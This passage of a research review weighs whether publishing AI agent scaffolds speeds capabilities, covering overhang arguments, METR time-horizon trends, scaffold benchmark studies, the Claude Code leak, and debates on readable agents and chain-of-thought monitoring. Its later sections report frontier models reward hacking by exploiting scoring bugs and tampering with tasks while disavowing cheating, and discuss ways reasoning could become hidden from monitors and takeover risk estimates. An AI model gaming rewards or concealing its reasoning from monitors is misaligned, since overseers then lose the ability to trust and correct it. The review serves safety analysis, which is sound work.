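Optical cables fit the expected shape better, because progress paused and then returned fully to the trend. But the pause came from the technology itself, since the fourth generation of cables needed three changes to work at the same time. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, whenever physicists exhausted one design and found a new one. Heninger also looked at Prohibition, the United States' ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. He could not find good data on costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest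 that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After a temporary halt on experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, scientists adopted strict guidelines, and the rules are still stricter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, and the people return slowly. If the banned technology is a major source of demand for its main input, the input also improves more slowly during the ban. This would apply to a pause in AI, which accounts for a large share of demand for the most advanced chips.

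The search is good evidence against assuming that AI would catch up after a pause. It is weaker evidence about agents in 2023, which had received little attention but had not been banned or scared investors away. The land speed record is the best comparison in that respect. Private buyers could get jet engines from about 1958, but hardly anyone had money to put them in cars, so their potential went unused for five years. This is roughly Christiano's mechanism, in a field with very little money. Heninger thinks someone would have built a jet car earlier if the record had mattered more.

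Stein-Perlman also notes that a ceiling on training produces no jump if it rises gradually. If it ends suddenly, he thinks two years without progress followed by two years' worth at once would be worse than steady progress, because time with nearly dangerous models is especially valuable. But he calls it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI is bad because of overhang, and he says the argument clearly does not apply to slowing the spread of ideas.

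Withholding research on agents can create an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that allows a sudden jump in capabilities later. Computing power can build up this way during a pause, and an idea about agents can also sit unused until someone looks for it. Whether withholding an idea adds to the overhang depends on how hard the idea is to find. If it is easy to find, a later rush of investment will turn it up, so publishing it now mostly moves the gain forward. If it is hard to find, the rush may miss it, and withholding it delays progress without setting up a later jump. The prospect that faster progress now will be offset by slower progress later is therefore a reason to publish obvious fixes, but it gives hardly any support for publishing an original discovery.

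### How much potential existing models hold

In 2025 people in AI safety argued online about how much capability evaluators were missing in existing models. One side thought that people consistently underestimate this overhang. They argued that an hour spent learning to write better prompts still improved results enormously, and that evaluators were unlikely to get more out of a model than all the engineers who would work with it over the next few years. They also argued that companies selling coding agents must have had some reason to build elaborate scaffolds.

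The other side replied that METR had worked hard to improve its agents but had gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. So they doubted that even the best scaffold available three years later would change the results drastically. They worried more about post-training, because reasoning models had shown that it could have large untapped gains. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and the first prominent example was OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

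OpenAI's later models support the second side. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training and from using more computing for reinforcement learning. So there was a large overhang after 2023, much as Christiano had feared, but a good part of it could be used up only by further training, not by published prompts and scaffolds.

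### The time-horizon trend

If companies had collected this potential all at once, METR's time horizons should show a sudden jump. They show something closer to a steeper slope. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026, after increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
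| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row combines new estimates with old ones for the earliest models. Horizons that double every 196 days grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, and those that double every 89 days grow by a factor of about 17. Two years at the faster rate produce as much growth as almost four and a half years at the slower one.

The March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 both had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes on the new tasks. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached about two hours, GPT-5 reached three hours and 34 minutes (METR had earlier estimated two hours and 17 minutes), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached five hours and 20 minutes. The highest figures are the least certain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The choice of tasks also affects the trend,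 as the difference between the columns shows. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed the doubling times, but it addressed uncertainty about how long people take, not the choice of tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that reinforcement learning might bring a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but it did not. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had involved no very large jumps, despite a great increase in reinforcement learning. He estimated that the horizon doubled around every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

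A few months later, the same kind of forecast looked too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra did not take the number literally, but she thought her forecasts already looked much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026).

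The change is much smaller when models can't write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests them on 43 benchmarks without chain of thought. Under these conditions, GPT-5.5 correctly answers half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and the time horizon without chain of thought has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two trends aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that much of the recent growth comes from models learning to reason in text and act over many steps, which reinforcement learning trains them to do.

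If that growth came from an overhang, it should slow down at some point. Developers could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their computing, but not once it had become a large part. Some people who followed the figures therefore expected a return to the old pace in 2026 or 2027, but this has not happened yet. METR's update of November 2026, which added much longer tasks, found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. The slowdown may only be late, or AI's own contribution to research may have replaced the gains that ran out. The record since 2023 supports the first half of Christiano's argument, that large, easy gains can build up unnoticed, but does not yet show slower progress later making up for faster progress now.

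### If the next jump is the dangerous one

Returned time is useless if it arrives after a catastrophe. Let *q* be the chance that a dangerous system appears before the slowdown does. The net value of a day of acceleration becomes

(1 − *q*)*rv* − 1.

With Christiano's *r* of 0.5 and *v* of 2, a *q* of 20% turns his break-even result into a loss of 0.2 days, and a *q* of 50% turns it into a loss of 0.5 days. This concern was fairly remote when agents got stuck on web pages, but it is serious now. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without needing people, less than a year away.

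Christiano considered a version of this worry in 2023 and wrote that he would hold his position more strongly if someone told him that existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design. The most important thing, in his view, would then be to notice the overhang, slow the development of models beyond GPT-4, and get as much useful work as possible out of models that were still relatively safe. Developing stronger models first would mean discovering the design when it was far more dangerous.

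His reply assumes that developers or governments would slow down once they noticed. If they did not, publishing the design would give everyone the dangerous agent at once. A researcher who found such a design could instead publish the agent's scores, let a trusted evaluator confirm them, and keep the scaffold private. Other engineers would learn that the design exists and start looking for it, so they would probably find it sooner than if nothing were published, but governments would have at least some time to act first.

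## How much does a published agent design add, and how soon would others find it?

How much a publication speeds up work on agents depends on how far it improves on existing designs and how long others would have taken to find the same improvement. Suppose a new scaffold lengthens agents' time horizons by 10%. At METR's recent doubling time of 89 days, that equals about 12 days of ordinary progress. If another team would have published the same design a month later, the field is about 12 days ahead for one month.

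Measured effects of scaffolds range from none to a hundredfold reduction in cost, mostly because researchers have compared different things. A scaffold can look excellent next to a bad one, be no better than the best public one, and work only with the model its designer used. Publishing a scaffold gives readers something new only if it outperforms the best one already public, and it helps them only if it works with the models they have.

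### Gains over a weak scaffold

The largest effects come from a public collection of agent test results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. On some benchmarks, the same models ran in both a scaffold built for that kind of task and a generalist scaffold with the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on software repair.

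*Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later version of the leaderboard with 18 models. In the strongest cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The paper compares this saving to two years of progress, because the price of a fixed level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year. After allowing for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

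They also warn that these results depend on using the generalist scaffold as the baseline, and for some tasks it was a very poor one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard results in which GPT-5 repaired 46% of a small set of software faults with SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for this work, but only 12% with the generalist. SWE-agent has been public since 2024, so a developer who wanted to repair software would not have started from 12%. The hundredfold figure also seems to come from curves that join each scaffold's best results with any model, so the cheaper run may have used a cheaper model. When Kapoor and colleagues kept the model the same, the generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

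A more controlled test found differences of up to 28 percentage points. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models 139 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model tried each question three times in each of three scaffolds:

- a simple loop with no separate planning stage;
- a team made up of a planner, an actor that carries out subtasks and a rater that checks progress;
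- a planner that writes a complete plan, followed by an executor that carries it out.

On the harder questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time in the simple loop and 84% of the time with the planner, actor and rater. The choice of scaffold made little difference to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose scores differed by 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Among Anthropic's three models, the strongest gained the most on hard questions, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds.

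The 28-point gap leaves out runs that broke because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor, so the test cannot separate the effect of planning from the effect of the tools. Starace had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so a separate planning step may have replaced thinking that Opus would normally have done by itself.

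Zhang and colleagues built a weak scaffold on purpose. Their minimal version did not shorten long histories, retry failed commands or check results. The improved version shortened histories and retried, and the full version also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. They tested all three on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults, and got these success rates:

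| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Replacing the minimal scaffold with the full one added 8.5 to 13 points. But most public scaffolds already retry failed commands, and a developer who starts from one that does gains 1.5 to 9 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models, but they chose three models with very similar scores on a coding leaderboard, so small differences between models were to be expected.

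### Gains over the best public scaffold

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of engineering into Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents they sell. In February 2026 METR tested whether its own, more general scaffolds were making it underestimate models' time horizons. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions and others choose among them.

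METR found no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. When it repeatedly resampled its results at random, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

METR suggests that the products do better when a person is present. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user. In Claude Code, Opus once noticed at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR's adapted versions of the two products were still somewhat rough, and METR thinks small changes might have helped moderately. A shortage of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was probably not the problem, because giving Opus four times as many barely changed its time horizon.

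*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line problems. The scaffolds solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks with one model, and 38%, 46% and 46% with the other. Even the largest difference, 8 points, was barely distinguishable from chance. Yet OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Each scaffold reported its own token use, so some of that ratio may come from different ways of counting.

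None of these studies shows whether changing the scaffold affects results more than rerunning the same one. Models generate text partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore compares the effect of changing the scaffold with the variation between repeat runs. It tests seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines long and gives the model a single command-line tool.

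On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same setup. Changing the model altered 26%. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of about 445 easier tasks, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model, the difference was within 5 points, even after allowing for chance.

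There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds on the easier tasks, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a long response was cut off. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have wrongly concluded that OpenCode was worse or better in general.

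Liu and Han's paper also helps explain why other studies disagree. They cite research in which ten runs of one unchanged agent differed by up to 6 points, more than many of the gains developers advertise. In another study they cite, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A researcher can easily mistake a poor connection for a bad design. Internet access matters too. When Liu and Han's agents could go online, they fetched the published repair from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access.

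Continued work on a scaffold has not clearly raised success rates either. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open scaffold, with the same model throughout. Later releases did not solve a significantly larger share of 50 software tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well on the hardest tasks with a year-old release of Claude Code as with the current one.

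Some reports describe larger gains over reasonable public scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard for a harder software benchmark, on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. The 9.5-point difference could be real, since the tasks differ from Liu and Han's, but comparing leaderboard entries gives weaker evidence than repeated runs under the same conditions.

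The best current estimate is that a new general-purpose scaffold for coding adds at most a few percentage points to a strong model's success rate. This estimate does not cover work that lacks a good scaffold, or projects that take agents several days. Almost all of Liu and Han's hardest tasks would take a person one to four hours. A published method for coordinating hundreds of agents could add much more, and these tests would not detect it.

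A scaffold can also speed up the field by saving money. When computing power is scarce, a developer who halves the cost of each task can run twice as many agents. The savings depend on the model, just as success rates do. Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but less than 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5. OpenCode, which used the most tokens in Vats and Golev's test, was the cheapest scaffold for GLM-5.3-Flash.

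### Whether a design works with other models

Several research groups now use language models to improve scaffolds automatically. An agent attempts practice tasks, a model reads the failed runs and rewrites the prompts, tools or checks, and the system keeps the changes that help. The resulting scaffold is tuned to one model, but researchers can then freeze it and try it with others.

A scaffold tuned with one model sometimes works well with others. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold tuned with GPT-5.3-Codex improved the results of all six other models, by between 4 and 23 points. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), one developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. But how much of the gain carries over may depend on the tuning method. *AutoSaddler* (2026) compares several scaffolds tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 and then used with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The best raised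 Haiku's success rate from 30.0% to 35.6%, while one from a competing method raised it only to 30.2%.

Tuned scaffolds transferred much less well in other studies. *VERSE* (2026) reports that ten tuned scaffolds gave an average gain close to zero when moved to a new model. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a scaffold tuned for one model lowered another's success rate on security tasks by 12.2 points. The same scaffold raised the success rate of a weaker model, Gemma-4-31B, by 24.5 points, but one tuned for Gemma raised it by 32.2.

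The difference seems to depend on what a scaffold fixes. *VERSE* suggests that fixes for errors many models make, such as misplacing quotation marks in a command, carry over to other models, while fixes for one model's habits do not. ARC Evals' added sentence about web addresses corrected a particular mistake by GPT-4, so it would do little for someone whose model doesn't make it, but a better way to edit files could help almost everyone.

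Many of these gains were also measured against a bare starting scaffold. *Harness^2* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a publication adds, because its tuning started from OpenCode, which many developers already use. The resulting scaffold, tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash, added 17.3 points on coding tasks for GLM-5, 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.3 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A developer using one of the strongest models would therefore have gained much less from it than one using GLM-5.

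### Training a model inside its own scaffold

A scaffold may work poorly with another model because that model was trained in a different scaffold. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples from agents' runs trains a model to use commands in a particular format and tools with particular names, and to stop to plan or run tests at particular points. A new scaffold may require different commands and may lack the reminders that the model learned to rely on.

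Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested models before and after such training. One of them had learned from runs in a public scaffold called OpenHands. These are its success rates on SWE-bench Verified:

| Scaffold in the test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 24.5 |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 19.2 |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 8.2 |
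| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 6.4 |

The training helped everywhere, but in mini-SWE-agent only about a quarter of the gain remained. Another model with OpenHands training solved 8.4% of the tasks in OpenCode, down from 18.4% before that training, because OpenCode could not read the model's command format. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a similar problem with a fine-tuned model that solved 35.0% of a set of software tasks in the scaffold its developers had built alongside it, but 24.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

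Gundlach and colleagues speculate that large developers could use this to stay ahead. Anthropic, for example, could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, until neither worked nearly as well without the other. A published or stolen scaffold would then be worth much less to anyone without the model. There is little sign of such dependence in coding so far. In Liu and Han's test, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. The strongest models may be better at adapting to unfamiliar tools than the small open models in Thangarajah and colleagues' test.

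Researchers who publish transcripts should consider this effect, because others can use successful runs as training data. Thangarajah and colleagues collected 576 successful runs in Claude Code, each with a separate planning stage, and fine-tuned a model on them. The model improved even in scaffolds it had not seen in training. A published scaffold may not suit readers' models, but publishing several hundred good transcripts with it lets readers train a model to fit.

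### How soon others would find the same design

It is hard to measure how much longer others would have taken to find an idea if it had not been published, but how often separate groups reach the same idea gives some evidence. In 2020, users of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, noticed that it solved problems better when it wrote out its steps. Google researchers published this as a general method, chain-of-thought prompting, in January 2022. Keeping that paper private would not have kept the technique secret, but the technique had not spread far on its own in more than a year. Even an idea that is easy to find can need a publication before most people use it.

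Published code often seems to matter less than the idea behind it, judging by the case of LangChain, the open-source framework that ARC Evals cited in its defence. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None ran on LangChain or any similar framework; their developers had all written their own loops. When LangChain's developers later built an agent, they arrived at much the same features as the others, including to-do lists and the ability to hand subtasks to other agents.

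Automatic improvement of scaffolds is a more recent example. Of the methods Zhang and colleagues cite, AutoHarness and Meta-Harness appeared in March 2026 and Agentic Harness Engineering in April. The six methods described above followed between July and November. These nine inventions were not all independent, since later groups could build on earlier work and all of them could draw on a 2024 paper about automated agent design. Still, a team that had the idea in February 2026 and kept it private would probably have delayed the field by only a few weeks.

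Lists of simultaneous discoveries make the delay before others find an idea look shorter than it is on average, because they can't include ideas that only one group had and kept private. A researcher who thinks an idea is obvious has some evidence for this if competitors are working on the same problem with the same models, but much less if the idea came from a surprising observation in the researcher's own transcripts.

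Automatic search also shortens the delay gained by withholding an individual scaffold. The method in *Reinforcement Building* needs only a few hundred practice runs to build one, so a developer can replace a withheld scaffold by paying for the search. The search needs tasks that a computer can grade, so a researcher who withholds a scaffold but publishes a large suite of such tasks may be giving other developers most of what they need to rebuild it.

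Copying a finished product can be faster still. OpenAI announced Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025. Hugging Face released an open version within about two days. It scored 55% on GAIA, the benchmark that Starace used, against 67% for OpenAI's agent. Hugging Face could copy the general design, but OpenAI had also trained a model for this kind of research.

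Barbaste and colleagues compared the code of eight agents in April and July 2026 and found that competitors had begun to imitate one another closely. Within about three months, OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for the points where users can insert their own commands, and could import Claude Code's settings and past sessions. In the same period, OpenHands had become able to read extensions written for Claude Code.

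This shows how quickly developers copy something they can see, but it is weaker evidence about designs that stay private. Other developers can learn a good deal from the behaviour of an agent that a company sells, but almost nothing from an evaluator who keeps notes and transcripts on a private server.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code's scaffold, though the models it ran on stayed private. According to Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026), version 2.1.88 included a file with 512,000 lines of readable code. People copied it thousands of times within hours, and programmers soon rewrote it in other languages.

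No one seems to have directly measured how much the leak improved other agents, but tests from before and after it suggest that the effect on success rates was small. A month before the leak, METR published a comparison in which Claude Code was no better than a simple loop at METR's tasks. Several months after the leak, Liu and Han found Claude Code roughly level with mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode's developers might have borrowed ideas from the leaked code, but mini-SWE-agent is too simple to contain much of it.

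Other developers may have learned more about building a product. Barbaste and colleagues, who used a copy of the leaked code, conclude that large commercial scaffolds differ from minimal ones mainly in safety controls, recovery from errors, cost and ways for users to add features. The leak also exposed Anthropic's defences against distillation. A competitor who used that information to train a model on Claude's outputs could gain more from doing so than from any part of the scaffold.

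For coding agents, the evidence so far suggests that protecting scaffolds matters less than protecting models, contrary to Gundlach and colleagues' suggestion that it may be as important. Someone who stole Claude Opus 5.5 could have run it in a free scaffold and got nearly the same results, but someone with only the leaked scaffold still needed a good model.

### Open-weight models and who gains from a publication

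Developers of closed models can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do this when someone runs an open-weight model on private computers. It therefore matters how soon a published design becomes useful with open-weight models.

On ordinary software repair, open models have sometimes been very close behind closed ones. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the open-weight GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 scored 65.5% and 60.5% in the full scaffold, against 63.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Kimi K2.6 followed in April. The comparison somewhat favors open models, because Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores.

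The gap is wider on harder tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 36 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in every scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B, which they ran on their own machines, never solved more than 20, and none of the other models they tried in all three scaffolds solved more than 27. Changing the scaffold did not bring any of these models close to Opus. Most of them were small or inexpensive, though, so the best open models would probably have done better.

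Published scaffolds may still narrow the gap a little. GLM-5 gained 17 points in *Harness^2* and 23 in *MemoHarness*, far more than the Claude models in the same tests. Weaker models make more of the basic errors that a scaffold can catch. In Starace's results, however, Opus gained more than Haiku on the hard questions, and Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to favour the companies with the most expensive models.

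Who gains from publishing a design also depends on which models can use it. Suppose open models trail the best closed ones by four months, and other people would have found a new design within two. If the design needs the abilities of the newest closed models, publication gives users of those models a two-month head start. It doesn't help users of open models, who must wait four months for a capable enough model, and by then others would have found the design anyway. If the design already works with today's open models, both groups get it two months early, and nobody can withdraw it from people who run the models themselves.

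## Are agents built from readable steps safer than systems trained end to end?

A published scaffold may help people build AI systems that are easier to supervise than the alternatives. Christiano believed this in 2023, and it was one of his two reasons for sharing research on agents. If he was right, speeding up agents does less harm than speeding up AI in general, and might lower the risk that a misaligned system takes control. Since then, people have learned a great deal about AI systems by reading their reasoning, but developers have mostly not built agents the way Christiano had in mind.

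### The argument for readable steps

Suppose a charity wants an AI system to raise money. A developer could let a model try thousands of strategies in a simulation and train it to favor whichever bring in the most. If false invoices bring in money, this training makes the model more likely to send them, although nobody wanted that. Alternatively, the developer could give a language model the goal in words, ask what a good fundraiser would do next, carry out that step and ask again. The model has learned from human writing which steps people consider sensible, so it is less likely to propose false invoices. If it does propose them, someone reading the plan can stop it.

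Christiano gave several reasons to prefer systems that work in such steps:

- The model's guess about what people would approve of affects every step. Nobody has to define a measurable goal, so there is less danger of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.
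- A good scaffold lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability. He thought this would reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other aim.
- People can see more easily what the system is doing and why, and can intervene at more points.

He was comparing systems of equal ability. On this view, a company that can choose between a better scaffold and a larger model should choose the scaffold. But it can also combine the two. A commenter on his essay expected developers to rely on agents anyway, and so saw no need to speed this up. The commenter also thought it an open question whether gaining ability from a more elaborate scaffold is safer than gaining the same amount from a better model.

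The tests of tuned scaffolds suggest that a better scaffold usually adds much less to the strongest models than to weaker ones. The benefit Christiano described is therefore smallest for the most capable models, which are also the most likely to be able to take control.

Christiano expected developers to keep training their models. He wanted them to use chain of thought and scaffolds to get better results from a model, then train it to produce those results more directly. During training, an overseer would judge each action without waiting for its outcome, so it would give the false invoices a low mark even if they would have raised a lot of money. Another commenter worried that the agent could learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes. Christiano saw a good chance that systems trained this way would be uncompetitive, in which case developers would need to find new techniques or make careful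 use of outcomes.

### Goals written as sentences

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They discuss agents that store their beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in a file. A language model reads the file, forms a plan and updates the file as it observes the results. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023, where a model used each agent's important memories of the day to write that agent's plan for the next.

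They argue that this design helps with three problems:

- *Reward misspecification*, where the reward fails to capture the goal. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, developers rewarded a system for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race. People can give a language agent the goal in a sentence: win the race.
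- *Goal misgeneralisation*, where a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. One system learned to open chests with keys in a place with many chests and few keys. In a place with many keys and few chests, it turned out to have the goal of collecting keys as well. A language agent can record that it wants to open chests and that keys are only a means.
- *Uninterpretability*. People can explain and predict what a language agent does from its recorded beliefs and desires, much as they do with one another.

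Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who assumed that someone builds AGI and multiplied four probabilities. He gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones, 65% that some systems would then meet inputs that make them seek power, 40% that they would permanently disempower humanity, and 95% that this would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should reduce it roughly tenfold, mostly by lowering the first and third probabilities. For example, if those fell to 15% each and the second fell to 50%, the product would be about 1%. The estimate covers loss of control but not deliberate misuse, as Kirk-Giannini repeated in reply to a critic.

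A tenfold reduction seems too optimistic, because a sentence in a file guides the agent only if the model acts on it. The model is still a neural network whose workings are hard to interpret, and training it on results may give it aims that no file records. Salib and Goldstein (2025) have since argued, in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers*, that language models pose risks of their own, even though they do not pursue the arbitrary, hard-to-comprehend goals of the classic arguments about AI risk.

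### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Christiano was describing a technology that developers would soon abandon. He expected them to train agents on complicated, game-like tasks to teach them long-term planning, which would then happen inside the model, where nobody could read it. Habryka considered this one of the worst ways to build AI if the aim is to align it. He suggested that Christiano say he favoured one particular way of building agents, not agents in general.

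Christiano revised the essay to make clear that he meant improvements to scaffolds, which he thought would do little to help anyone train agents end to end. He also defended his forecast. Models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning, and they seemed to have learned this almost entirely by copying human reasoning. Both men were willing to bet, and their expectations differed on several points:

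| | Habryka | Christiano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end training | Would make a big difference to performance | Would make at most a marginal difference |
| Written reasoning | Would become less faithful as models internalised the work | Would pull further ahead of instant answers |
| Splitting tasks into subtasks | Had hardly ever beaten good prompting | Added little so far but would soon be important |

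Another participant mentioned Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well with an elaborate scaffold and did worse when its designers removed parts of the scaffold. Habryka accepted the example but guessed that OpenAI, given the same problem, would use a lot of reinforcement learning and a simple scaffold that hardly affected the result.

He was right about training, because reinforcement learning on results produced the reasoning models and much of the progress since then. He was also largely right that elaborate scaffolds would matter little, at least for coding. Christiano was right that the advantage of written reasoning would grow, at least up to GPT-5.5.

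Developers built something neither of them had described, a model that was trained on results but still wrote most of its difficult reasoning in fairly ordinary language. Habryka's worry about training came true, but at first people could still read the steps.

### Reward hacking

Training on results did bring back the problem Christiano had hoped to avoid. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code or tampering with the task set-up. The models disavowed cheating when METR asked, and they showed awareness that users did not want it, so they had not misunderstood the request.

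The reward hacking METR observed counts against Christiano's forecast that agents could become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. It is weaker evidence against the design he recommended, because developers had trained the models on measurable goals, which he had warned against. It is a more direct problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that language agents are safe partly because people state their goals in plain language. The models METR tested were given the goal that way and could explain it, but they pursued the score anyway.

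### Why the reasoning stayed readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why training on results had not made language models' reasoning unreadable. Its writers included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR, along with Kokotajlo and Greenblatt.

The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, is part of the explanation. It produces text one token at a time, and for each token it passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through a written token. A model with 100 layers can therefore do roughly 100 sequential steps of computation before it has to write something down. To solve a problem that needs 1,000 sequential steps, it has to use its text as working memory about ten times. Because the model first learned from human writing,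 it tends to use words with their usual meanings.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to think out loud on hard problems from a habit of doing so, which models also have on easier ones. A monitor can learn something from the habit, but it is less dependable than the need because it may disappear under training or when a model has reason to hide its thoughts. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) supports the distinction. When a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using the clue.

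The necessity protects people only against harms that take difficult reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst do, such as sabotage that requires planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave the question open. They also list several ways in which developers could lose the benefit:

- Much more training on results may let the reasoning drift away from ordinary language, since only the final answer earns a reward.
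- Developers may reward the reasoning itself for being short, polite or harmless, which can make it a less accurate account of how the model reached its decision.
- Training the final answers to look good can affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.
- A new architecture may let the model do long reasoning without writing it down.

Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether companies should show users the full chain of thought, because a company that shows it may come under pressure to train away anything embarrassing.

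### Reasoning outside language

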